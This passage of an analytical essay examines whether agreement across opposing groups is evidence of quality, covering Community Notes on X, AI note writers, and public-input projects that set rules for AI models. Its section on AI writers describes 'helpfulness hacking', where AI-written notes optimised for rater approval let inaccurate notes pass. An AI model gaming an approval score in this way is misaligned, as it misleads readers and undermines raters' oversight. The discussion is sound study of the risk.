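Much of the information comes from the writers, since 71% of the posts they pick are false before any ratings are considered. When a note passes, the share of false posts rises to 81%. Notes on false posts pass 27.5% of the time and notes on true posts 15.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. When a note fails, the share falls only to 67%, with a likelihood ratio of 72.5/84.5, or 0.86.

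The figures are rough. Random mistakes by Grok would push both ratios towards 1, so a pass may be stronger evidence than 1.8 suggests. It may also be weaker evidence, if raters were influenced by Grok. And whether a post is false is not quite the same as whether the note on it is accurate.

But the imbalance between passing and failing comes from how few notes pass, and doesn't depend on Grok. Suppose 10% of accurate notes and 1% of inaccurate notes pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a note is accurate by 10, while a failure multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or 0.91. Even if no inaccurate notes passed, a failure would only multiply the odds by 0.90, because 90% of accurate notes would still fail. So someone who finds no note under the photo of the flooded street learns very little about when it was taken.

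A verdict of "not helpful" may carry more information than a failure to pass. About 3% of all notes had received that verdict by January 2025, according to Borenstein and colleagues' figures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 209 accurate election notes that were hidden, and only one of them had received it. The Center's researchers had chosen the best note on each post, so some difference was to be expected. Even so, the other 208 were hidden only because raters had not agreed that they were helpful.

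## Does the score remain evidence when AI writes to win it?

Most of the evidence that passing notes are accurate comes from notes that people wrote. AI systems now write more than half of the notes that X displays, and their developers select and train them to win approval from raters on both sides. A measure often becomes less informative once people try to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Exam results, for example, show less about what pupils know if teachers drill them on past papers.

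### The best of 200 drafts

Suppose 80% of a writer's drafts are accurate, and that 50% of the accurate drafts and 10% of the inaccurate ones would win enough approval to appear. If the writer submits one draft per post, 95% of the notes that appear are accurate.

Now suppose that a few of these passing drafts are exceptionally agreeable: 1% of all accurate drafts and 5% of all inaccurate ones. The difference is plausible because a draft that doesn't have to fit the facts can include whatever both sides would like to hear. For each post, the writer produces several drafts, predicts perfectly how much approval each would get, and submits only the one with the most.

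| Drafts per post | Submitted notes that pass | Passing notes that are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 95% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% |
| 50 | 100% | 66% |
| 200 | 100% | 46% |

With 200 drafts to choose from, the writer nearly always finds an exceptionally agreeable one, and more than half of those are inaccurate. The raters are as honest and careful as before, but everything the writer submits now passes, whether or not it is accurate. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of accuracy.

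A separate fact-check would prevent most of the damage. If the writer first discarded nine in ten of the inaccurate drafts, 91% of the notes chosen from 200 drafts would be accurate. Human writers also want their notes to appear, but few would write 200 versions and predict how each would be rated.

### How AI writers work on X

X admitted its first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the Community Notes team, describes the rules. Anyone can build an AI writer, but it must pass three checks on 50 practice notes before raters see its work. At least 95% of the notes need working links, and at least 98% must get past a filter for abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion, trained on past ratings, then predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's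 claim without adding opinion. None of the checks tests whether the notes are true. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started this process and 32 of them had published notes for rating.

An AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found not helpful, divided by all its notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful on notes with enough ratings, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

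The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, uses predicted ratings at nearly every step. One model picks out posts that are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research the post, and each writes up to three drafts or writes none. The system keeps each version's best draft according to ClaimOpinion, and other models reject drafts predicted to fail. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and can delete a poorly rated note after only three ratings.

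One step does examine evidence. For posts with images or video, a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites. If a note claims that a photo of a flooded street is from 2015, the cited page must contain the same photo.

In 28 days of June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes about 240,000 times and submitted them about 40,000 times, and about 3,600 of the submissions produced a helpful note. Much of this selection is a choice of which posts to write on, which need not favour inaccurate notes. Choosing among three drafts also does little harm in the example above. About 91% of the submissions did not succeed, so X is far from the point where every submission passes.

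### Training on the votes

Training can have a much stronger effect than choosing among three drafts. One of the two versions of Grok, CN Grok, was trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. Such training makes a model more likely to write the kinds of drafts people receive well, so a single draft from it can resemble the best of many from a model without that training.

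Several members of X's team had helped to propose this approach a year earlier in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), which called it Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. A model would predict how different types of raters would judge a draft and calculate the note intercept those ratings would produce. The AI writer would receive the predicted intercept as its reward. The same score would then determine which notes appear and influence how AI systems learn to write them.

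Li and colleagues called this danger "helpfulness hacking". They warned that if helpfulness and accuracy diverge, "highly-polished but misleading notes could be more likely to pass". More capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot. They also listed the risks of a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, people losing interest in writing notes, and more notes than raters can handle. Their suggested remedies included rewards for unfamiliar styles, and AI systems that argue for and against a note to help raters judge it.

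### What raters like about AI notes

The R Street Institute compared 31,464 AI notes with 392,451 human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Raters found 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes helpful. Among notes on politics, they found 15.8% of the AI notes and 5.7% of the human notes helpful. Once submitted, AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict, compared with 6.3 hours for human notes.

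The gap may partly reflect which posts AI writers choose. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The human notes passed more often (18% against 13%), but they usually came first and so collected more ratings. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons. Raters seem to prefer AI notes, but by much less than R Street's figures suggest.

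The reasons raters give show a larger difference between AI and human notes in perceived bias than in perceived accuracy. When R Street's figures are combined, raters marked AI notes as argumentative or biased in about 6.7% of all ratings, compared with 11.8% for human notes, and as incorrect in 10.1%, compared with 11.2%. Li and Bakker likewise found that raters saw less bias in AI notes and praised their sources more, but chose "incorrect" about as often, with no significant difference, although the AI writer cited news sites with better independent ratings for factual reporting. Both studies found that raters more often considered AI notes unnecessary, for instance because the AI had taken a joke literally.

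Tone improves much more than perceived correctness. This could be because the writer is optimised for approval, or because it is polite and about as accurate as everyone else. Raters' tags can't distinguish these explanations, because raters persuaded by a false note wouldn't tag it "incorrect".

Raters have caught some plain errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that wrongly dated a video of the October 2025 protests in Boston to 2017. Another note overlooked Donald Trump's second term. Neither won approval, although a screenshot of the Boston note spread and a US senator repeated its claim.

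X's own June 2026 evaluation measured output and efficiency. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while using only 22% of all ratings. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. Daily output of helpful notes from all writers grew by 86% between the arrival of AI writers and September 2026. Readers may therefore be seeing a larger number of accurate notes, even if a passing score has become weaker evidence of quality.

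These evaluations did not have experts check the accuracy of the AI notes that passed. The finding that 97% of vaccine notes were accurate comes from 2022 and 2023, before X admitted AI writers. A direct test would have fact-checkers judge AI and human notes with equal scores, without knowing who wrote which. If the AI notes were less accurate, the same score would be weaker evidence of accuracy for AI notes than for human ones.

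X has also tried giving an AI writer reasons as well as ratings. In its Collaborative Notes, Grok writes a draft and contributors suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the system most readily adopted suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and that scores rose most after suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim. A correction can contain a fact that no rating would convey. But few people take part, and only 1.8% of these notes have reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

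### One company behind most of the notes

Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, an article in Indicator, which covers online deception. In October, *Briefing*, which DiResta (2026) wrote with Indicator's journalists, reported that X itself ran the six dominant accounts, all powered by the Community Writer. In September, those six accounts produced more than 90% of AI notes and 55% of all helpful notes. The earlier article had described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers, which turned out to be largely wrong.

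X still can't publish these notes without the raters' approval. Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and obeys the same quotas as other AI writers, and X has released its code. DiResta points out that X's engineers can use Grok and X's data for free while outsiders have to pay, and that few outsiders could afford so many drafts. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of the notes from X's accounts succeed, which is no better than the rate for other leading bots. X's dominance therefore seems to come more from writing many notes than from writing better ones.

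Whether X has too much power over the programme is partly a question of fairness, but a more pressing concern for the quality reading is that so many notes now share one source of error. Human writers make different mistakes, and sometimes they write rival notes that expose one another's. If Grok misreads a certain kind of document, it may repeat the mistake in hundreds of notes. In June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had only AI proposals. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that nobody else researched the post, and that raters on both sides are relying on Grok's work.

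Asking Grok whether the note is right would not be an independent check either, because a similar model wrote the note. For the same reason, Wack and Warren's comparison of notes with Grok's verdicts becomes a weaker test of accuracy as Grok writes more of the notes.

More AI writers would help only if they used different evidence. DiResta found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so her election bot has to wait for journalists or fact-checkers to publish the same information. Other bots that face these blocks may depend on the same few articles.

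### The Habermas Machine

Some AI systems write to win approval because that is what their users want. The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, is designed to write statements that a group of people will endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, with 5,734 participants in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

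About five people each write a short opinion in private. A language model turns the opinions into perhaps 32 candidate statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The system then combines the predicted rankings under a voting rule that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. The participants rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set. The method has no opinion groups, so it isn't strictly bridging-based ranking, but it also selects for approval from people who disagree.

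In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who had been trained and could earn a bonus for winning. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

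The criticisms helped too. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. To check that people weren't simply favouring the latest version, the researchers also had the machine write revisions without seeing the criticisms, and participants ranked these lower. Members' positions moved closer together over the session, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions.

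*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay on the system, reports that the simulated election did the most to raise endorsement. In that step, the system writes many drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval, which is the same procedure that ruined accuracy in the example of the 200 drafts.

### When approval is the goal

The value of approval depends on what it is used to judge. A statement of what five people can accept on the voting age succeeds if they accept it, but their approval is weak evidence for any factual claim it contains, such as how many 16-year-olds pay tax.

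If the score is read as a measurement, the main risk is that the predictions are wrong, and picking the highest one makes this worse. Suppose all 32 candidates would actually get 70% endorsement, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest prediction will then be about 80%, because the system picks the candidate with the largest overestimate. Errors can also be unfair, since language models may wrongly predict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Asking the participants directly reveals both problems, and Tessler and colleagues did this.

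Optimisation does the least harm if the score is read as a definition of consensus. On that reading, whichever statement wins under the rules is the consensus. An AI that writes to win is then doing what any election candidate does, and a statement picked from 200 drafts is as much the consensus as one written in a single attempt. Someone could still object to the rules, for instance because they let one entrant submit far more than the others.

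Optimising text for the score does the most harm if the score is treated as evidence of quality, because collecting more votes can't correct the resulting errors. If a writer has found a wording that makes both sides accept the wrong year for a flood, a larger sample of raters will probably accept it too.

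## Do AI norm-setting tools treat cross-group agreement as evidence of quality?

Several projects have used bridging scores to choose rules for AI systems. Designers who treat a high score as a sign that a rule is good face the same problems as Community Notes, such as errors that both sides share and text written to win approval. Those who treat it as a measure of what people accept need to worry more about who voted and whether the finished rules match what the voters approved. Designers seldom discuss this choice, but it shows in the mistakes they guard against and the checks they run.

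### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Someone writes a list of principles, the constitution, and an AI model uses it to judge which of several possible responses is best. Those judgements help train the final model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried taking the principles from the public.

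For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis and had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not put into effect, leaving 275 statements.

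Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by GAC, the product of the two groups' estimated agreement rates. (Their chart shows groups of 708 and 386 members, in total 92 more than the reported number of participants.) Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95 ideas. The cut-off was a GAC of 0.723, which a statement reaches if 85% of each group agrees with it.

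The cut-off was barely above the median of 0.70, so nearly half of the statements met it. The groups also had few sharp disagreements to bridge. Huang and colleagues measured polarization as 1 minus the gap between the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median statement scored 0.25, as it would if 80% agreed, 5% disagreed and the rest passed.

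The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

### Valid as a measure of what?

Huang and colleagues tried to avoid biasing the constitution in order "to maintain construct validity". A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure. An intelligence test lacks it if the scores mostly reflect reading speed. Here the concept is "a public's preferences for LM [language model] behavior".

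Huang and colleagues discuss threats to validity that include the choice of score and the merging and rewording of statements. Any of these could make the constitution misrepresent what participants wanted. If agreement between the groups were meant as evidence of quality, another obvious threat would be that both groups mistakenly wanted the same bad principles. Huang and colleagues don't treat this as a threat, which makes sense if they were measuring preferences.

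Their other argument for GAC is that it helps protect people from the "tyranny of the majority". That is a reason to give a minority a say whether or not its members know more than anyone else. GAC gives each group the same power on every question, whereas someone looking for evidence of quality would count the minority's approval only where it was informative, and would discount it on questions where the minority had been misled.

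Protecting minorities could also fit the definition reading, and one part of the paper leans that way. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI developers should use a fair process to find principles that people widely consider fair, rather than look for "the true moral theory". They present their method as one possible process of this kind because every participant can write and vote on equal terms. But they also ask whether the resulting constitution validly represents the public's preferences, so they assume that a fair vote can still produce a constitution that misrepresents the voters.

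Huang and colleagues say that there was no particular "true" reference point for the cut-off. They chose 95 ideas to make the two constitutions comparable and reduce the risk of problems in training. A larger survey could correct a measured score, for example by showing that a statement's real GAC was 0.68, but no survey could show that 95 was the wrong number, because the cut-off was the designers' decision.

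The researchers did test the quality of the model they trained. On a benchmark for social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias than the comparison model in all nine categories, and the two models scored about the same on tests of language understanding and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the landing was real, while the comparison model refused to answer.

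These results come from comparing two whole constitutions, so they can't show that a high GAC picks out better principles. The improvement might come from the subjects the public raised, such as the needs of people with disabilities, rather than from how the researchers ranked the statements. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to train a third model on public statements that ranked too low to be included.

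*C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing and evaluating AI constitutions, later reused this material. Its list of 185 candidate principles includes the public statements with the most disagreement as well as those with the most agreement. Keeping unpopular statements makes sense if a principle's popularity does not determine how useful it is in training.

### Guidelines that GPT-4 drafted from popular answers

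Also in 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. One team, Konya, Schirch and colleagues, produced guidelines for how AI assistants should handle questions about medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023).

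For each topic, 250 to 300 Americans learned about the issue, answered open questions online and voted on one another's answers. Software predicted the votes they hadn't cast. The team grouped participants by characteristics such as age, religion and political party, then ranked each answer by its agreement rate in the group that agreed with it least. They call this score, max-min agreement, "a proxy for consensus".

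GPT-4 summarised the top answers and turned them into 30 to 40 draft clauses. For each clause, it also picked the best supporting answer and estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly that answer implied the clause. The team multiplied this estimate by the answer's max-min agreement to get a "justification score". The facilitators then chose 7 to 15 clauses, which experts revised. A second group of participants commented on the revised guidelines, and about 1,000 more people voted on the final version. Overall support was 75–81%, and no demographic group's support fell below 70%.

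The supporting answer, which the team calls "evidence", is evidence that a clause reflects what the participants agreed on. It is not evidence that the clause is good, though the phrase "justification score" makes it sound that way. A popular answer that led to harmful medical advice would justify its clause, in this sense, just as well as one that led to good advice.

Konya and colleagues also explicitly separate agreement across groups from quality. They describe policy-making as improving a policy's representativeness and its quality, where a high-quality policy is clear and unambiguous and reflects expert knowledge. Public input increases representativeness, and they write that "[i]ncreasing quality comes from expert input." They don't count the public's votes toward quality, as they would if they took agreement across groups as evidence of it.

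One change to the medical guidelines illustrates this separation. An early draft told the AI to rely on "trusted sources" without saying which ones. A doctor suggested a ranking, with the guidelines of medical societies at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom, and the team added it. In the final vote, 64% of the public supported the new clause, among the lowest levels for any clause in the three policies. The team reported this as the clause's level of support, not as a sign that doctors had ranked the sources badly.

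A screenshot of results from the vaccine dialogue gives another reason to keep agreement separate from quality. The question was how an AI should respond when experts disagree about a vaccine. One answer said that nobody should take "the vaccine" until researchers had done proper studies on humans, because animals respond differently. Another said that the AI should rely heavily on sources such as the US Centers for Disease Control and the World Health Organization. Both had 55% agreement overall, but the lowest agreement among the seven age, religion and gender groups in the screenshot was 51% for the first answer and 49% for the second. Max-min agreement across those groups would therefore rank the first answer higher, even though it doesn't address the question and seems to assume that vaccines skip human trials, while the second names relevant sources. The ranking may still be a perfectly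 accurate measurement of these participants' views.

The team lists the lack of any objective test of policy quality among the limitations of its process. It also says that facilitators could replace max-min agreement with another score, such as a simple count of approval, if a decision were necessary and no consensus existed. To show the range of options, the paper gives a general formula:

R(s) = Σ w_G × a(s, G) / Σ w_G

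w_G = (population share of G)^β × e^(−α × [a(s, G) − a_min(s)])

Here a(s, G) is group G's agreement with statement s, and a_min(s) is the lowest agreement in any group. The number β sets how much a group's size matters, and α sets how much extra weight goes to the groups that agree least. If α is 0 and β is 1, R is the overall agreement rate. If β is 0 and α is very large, R is max-min agreement.

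The earlier example has two statements and two groups of 700 and 300 people. Statement A has 95% agreement in the larger group and 40% in the smaller, while statement B has 75% in both. When β is 1, A wins if α is below about 0.52 and B wins if α is above that.

If agreement is evidence of quality, researchers could look for the best α by testing which value most reliably selects clauses that experts later judge to be good. Konya and colleagues instead describe the settings as different "normative notions around representation and consensus" and expect the right choice to vary with the situation. They also compare max-min agreement to a rule in welfare economics that judges a society by how well its worst-off member does, which is a standard of fairness rather than a test of who is right.

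### Separating what people want from what they predict

A follow-up project, *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), takes the division between public and experts further. It gives the example of Alice, who is judging an AI's replies to someone in a health crisis. She prefers whichever reply she thinks will give the person the best chance of survival. Because she has no medical expertise, she may often choose the wrong one, and it is then hard to tell from her choice what she wants. Two people with the same goal can also seem to disagree because they make different predictions.

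The 2024 project therefore asked the public only about objectives for mental health conversations: outcomes to bring about, outcomes to avoid, and values to respect. GPT-4 drafted the objectives from answers with high max-min agreement, and seven mental health experts improved them. About 300 people then voted. The team kept an objective if more than 75% of all voters and more than 66% of every demographic group supported it.

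The experts wrote rules meant to achieve these objectives and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule scored 1 if all of them expected it to help with every objective, and −1 if all expected it to do harm. The average rule scored 0.35, so the experts were far from unanimous about what would work. A language model then graded AI responses against the rules, and its grades correlated at 0.84 with experts' judgements of how well the responses served the objectives.

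Overall support for the three sets of objectives was 96–98%, compared with 76% for an earlier guideline on mental health. Konya and colleagues suspect that asking only about goals removed disagreements caused by different beliefs about the world. That may be part of the reason, but the objectives are also more general than the guideline, and people can agree more easily on a general goal than on a specific way to reach it.

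This is almost purely the measurement reading. The paper aims to find the "public will" and acknowledges that public support is an imperfect measure of it. As another measure, it suggests asking people, after longer deliberation, how much time they would give up for an objective. It brings in experts because public votes on rules mix what people want with predictions that may be wrong. Community Notes instead relies on the public's judgements about the world, since its scores are useful as evidence of accuracy only if raters are often right.

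### From "helpful" to "agree"

Konya's team used much the same process in 2024 with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The dialogues were not about rules for AI, but they are a useful test of the Community Notes algorithm in a different setting. Besides ranking statements by max-min agreement, the team fitted the Community Notes model to the participants' votes, entering 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. The global mean μ, a statement's intercept i_s and its polarity factor f_s work in the equation just as they do for notes. The team notes that votes on X are about helpfulness instead of agreement, but that "the math is the same".

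The meaning of the intercept does change between Community Notes and the peacebuilders' dialogues. In an April 2026 interview (archive.tw, 2026), Jay Baxter of Community Notes said that the vertical axis of a chart of notes shows "how helpful our algorithm thinks the note is". Helpfulness is a property of the note, and raters can misjudge it. In the peacebuilders' dialogues, the intercept is "a side-independent measure of agreement". It describes the voters and is not meant to detect any further quality of the statement.

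To illustrate what "side-independent" means, suppose 80 voters have a position of +1 on the main division and 40 have a position of −1. In the first group, 90% agree with a statement, so their average vote is 0.8. In the second, 40% agree, so their average is −0.2. If everyone is equally inclined to agree and the penalties are too small to matter, μ + i_s is 0.3, halfway between the two averages, which corresponds to 65% agreement. The raw rate is higher, at 73%, because the first group is larger. Max-min agreement is 40%.

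The intercept therefore estimates how likely a person midway between the sides would be to agree. In a bitter conflict there may be few or no such people, so the intercept is better understood as an average that gives each side equal weight. This holds only if the model places the sides at equal distances from zero, and it learns those positions from the votes.

An average can hide one side's opposition, and the team guarded against this. They picked statements by their distance from an ideal point with a polarity factor of 0 and an intercept of 2:

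distance = √(f_s² + (i_s − 2)²)

A statement with an intercept of 1.0 and no polarity is at a distance of 1.0. One with an intercept of 1.2 and a polarity of 0.8 is farther away, at 1.13, so it ranks lower despite its higher intercept. Unlike Community Notes, the published method does not filter out raters who disagree with the provisional verdict. Such a filter would have removed peacebuilders who reject popular statements, and their disagreement is part of what the team wanted to measure.

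Konya and colleagues held the final vote because errors and bias in the earlier steps could "rightfully delegitimize the claim" that the statements represent common ground. All five demands addressed to world leaders won at least 90% agreement on every side. The published statement with the least agreement, a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, won 84%. A poor result for a statement would have been evidence that the process had misjudged the participants, but the vote could not test whether an international fund, one of the five demands, would help to bring peace.

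The team doubts that its scores pick out useful statements, and warns that bridging may favour bland ones, which are easier to agree on but too general to serve as the basis for a peace agreement. Three of its members later helped test a related worry in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, which measures how far people disagree about what a policy permits in particular cases. If three-quarters of the judgements on a case are that the policy permits it, the disagreement is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the public discussions studied, ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

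That finding only partly answers the worry, because a statement can be unambiguous but still bland. Everyone may understand "We all must condemn violence" the same way and still learn nothing about where to draw a border.

Another of OpenAI's ten teams, a company called Energize AI, built a platform that Moats and Ganguly describe as a "community notes" approach to evaluating guidelines for AI. In *Aligned*, Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) report that tests with 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93% overall support. They present the platform as a more trustworthy, public-facing approach to AI safety. A trustworthy process might produce good rules, but the 93% figure measures support, not whether the guidelines make AI systems safer.

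### What a list of agreed principles leaves out

vTaiwan and Chatham House, a British policy institute, organised the Recursive Public project, also one of the ten. According to Moats and Ganguly, they started from the premise that too much emphasis on consensus could hide the variety of people's opinions. They used language models to group statements by theme and displayed the groups as a coloured map, instead of using Polis to extract the most popular statements. Carl Miller, who worked on the project, said that participation should keep "undulating in and out from the general to the particular".

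Moats and Ganguly think most of the other teams took the need for consensus for granted. OpenAI's call for proposals, which described a hypothetical system modelled on Polis, may partly explain this. Constitutional AI also needs a list of principles for a model to follow, and a map of disagreements doesn't supply one.

Recursive Public's worry is compatible with the measurement reading. A list of statements that 85% of each group accept can be accurate about those statements and still misrepresent the public, because it leaves out everything that divides people. In *Living constitutions*, a proposal for national AI models that uses no bridging score, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) object to the same omission. They argue that a constitution that resolves all disagreement into one settled text has represented only some of the people and "called the selection consensus". They would mark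 some provisions as contested and print the minority's version next to the main one.

### What the projects took from Community Notes

The table gives the reading that best fits each project. Recursive Public is absent because it did not use a score to choose winners.

| Project | Score | What the designers wanted to know | What they did with the winners | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | GAC | The public's preferences for AI behaviour | Merged and reworded them, then trained a model | Measurement, with a cut-off set by decision |
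| AI guidelines, 2023 | Max-min agreement | Informed public consensus | GPT-4 drafted clauses; experts and the public revised them; the public voted | Measurement |
| Mental health objectives, 2024 | Max-min agreement | Public will | GPT-4 drafted objectives; experts revised them; the public voted; experts wrote rules | Measurement |
| Peacebuilders' statements | Max-min agreement and Community Notes intercept | Common ground | A language model condensed them; experts reviewed them; participants voted | Measurement |
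| Aligned | Community Notes approach | Support for guidelines | Compiled a constitution | Probably measurement |

These projects arguably inherited the reasoning behind bridging as well as the arithmetic. Ovadya, who coined the term "bridging-based ranking", co-wrote the 2023 and 2024 papers. His collaborator Thorburn co-wrote the paper on the peacebuilders, which also thanks Baxter for helpful conversations. These people knew the argument that agreement between opponents is a sign of something more than popularity. The paper on the peacebuilders also repeats Ovadya and Thorburn's view that bridging should increase mutual understanding and trust.

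But the team used the scores to find common ground, then checked it by asking people whether they agreed. It didn't use the scores as evidence that a statement would build trust. Someone who took approval as a sign of future trust would have wanted to measure trust between the groups afterwards.

The history of the scores also suggests that they did not come directly from Community Notes. Anthropic's project took GAC from Polis, where people vote on opinions, and the 2023 team explained max-min agreement by comparing it to a principle of fairness. Konya's work first used the Community Notes equation with the peacebuilders, after the team had built its process around final votes and separate expert advice.

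Beltoft and colleagues treat votes on rules as evidence of quality in a computer simulation of their proposal. Each suggested provision is either harmful or harmless, but the voters can't see which. Honest committee members vote correctly 85% of the time, so the committee's majority is evidence about the hidden label, just as a jury's is in Condorcet's theorem. The simulation can show how many dishonest participants such a committee could withstand, but it assumes that provisions have such a label and that honest members detect it 85% of the time, so it can't show that either is true of real provisions and real people. None of the projects in the table makes those assumptions about its voters.

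Konya's team taught participants about AI and the issue before asking for their views, and Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never come across generative AI. These choices are a better reason to suspect that the designers still have some belief in the public's judgement. If they only wanted to know what the public accepts, it might seem odd to inform people first or to leave out those who know least.

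The measurement reading can explain this too. Konya and colleagues say they want to measure "informed public will", meaning what people would accept if they understood the issue. That is still a fact about people, but it is harder to establish than what they accept now, and it depends on who writes the teaching material. Better-informed people may also vote for better rules. But when the 2023 team needed to know which medical sources an AI should trust most, it asked doctors, then used the public vote to find out how many people would accept the answer.

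## Can agreement across groups show that a norm is good?

Someone who doubts a note about a flood photo can look for the original file, but it is much less clear how to check a rule such as "the AI should be impartial". Agreement between opponents can be evidence that this rule is good only if "good" means something the voters could get wrong. It might mean that the rule fits the moral facts, that people will go on accepting it once they live with it, or that no reasonable person could reject it. How useful a bridging score is depends on which of these the designers mean.

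### Moral facts that people partly track

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* (Schamberger, 2021) gives the example that if sex discrimination is wrong, it is wrong even in a society where everyone approves of it. If realists are right and people have some ability to recognise moral facts, the argument for trusting agreement between opponents about notes also applies to rules. A conservative may reject most progressive proposals, but if she rejects bad ones more often than good ones, her approval of a proposal is evidence that it is good.

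We can't assume that people are able to recognise moral facts. Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that if independent voters are each wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. If 101 such voters are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 2% of the time. Schamberger thinks prejudice could make voters right less than half the time, because a racist or sexist outlook distorts many judgements at once. He adds that biases would do little harm if similar numbers of people were biased in opposite directions. Bridging helps with opposing biases like these, but it doesn't correct a bias that both sides share.

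The United States Congress acted on such a bias in 1942. That February, President Franklin Roosevelt gave the army power to exclude people from parts of the country, and the army used it to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them US citizens. In March, Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders, and no member of either party voted against the law. Congress apologised in 1988 and blamed racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and a failure of political leadership. Republicans and Democrats opposed each other on many other subjects, but they shared this prejudice and fear, so a ranking by agreement between them would have put the law at the top.

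A realist can reply that one terrible error doesn't make agreement worthless in general. Experts could estimate how often agreement misleads in Community Notes by checking a sample of notes, but to do the same for rules, they would first have to know which rules are good, which is what the votes were supposed to help them find out. Without such a check, nobody knows whether opponents' approval makes a rule more or less likely to be good.

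Many moral judgements rest on factual claims, which makes part of the problem easier. A federal commission later found no documented case of espionage or sabotage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast, which removed the main excuse for their wartime incarceration. Support for an impartial AI may likewise rest on a belief that impartial answers leave people better informed, which an experiment could test. But if two people agree about all the effects of an AI staying neutral on abortion and still disagree about whether it should, no experiment will settle their disagreement.

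Schamberger also argues from disagreement between countries. If legislators were good at identifying moral facts that are the same everywhere, democracies should mostly reach the same decisions. But some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, euthanasia and certain drugs while others have refused. This argument is weaker against bridging than against majority voting, because bridging selects only positions that opposing groups accept, and so would select none on most of these issues.

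Democracies agree on some things, such as the abolition of slavery, and Schamberger accepts that there are good reasons to think they are right. But he denies that convergence alone shows they are right. His counterexample is that many Western states have recently restricted immigration and asylum, which he presumes most political philosophers would see as moral decline. The case against slavery is strong because of what slavery does to people, and it would be just as strong if fewer countries had accepted it.

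Conformity is another reason for caution. Hill and Garner argue in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that when people are signalling their virtue, a majority verdict is not significant evidence, because they conform so readily. Some people may support a statement like "AI should be respectful" because they know they are expected to.

### Rules that people go on accepting

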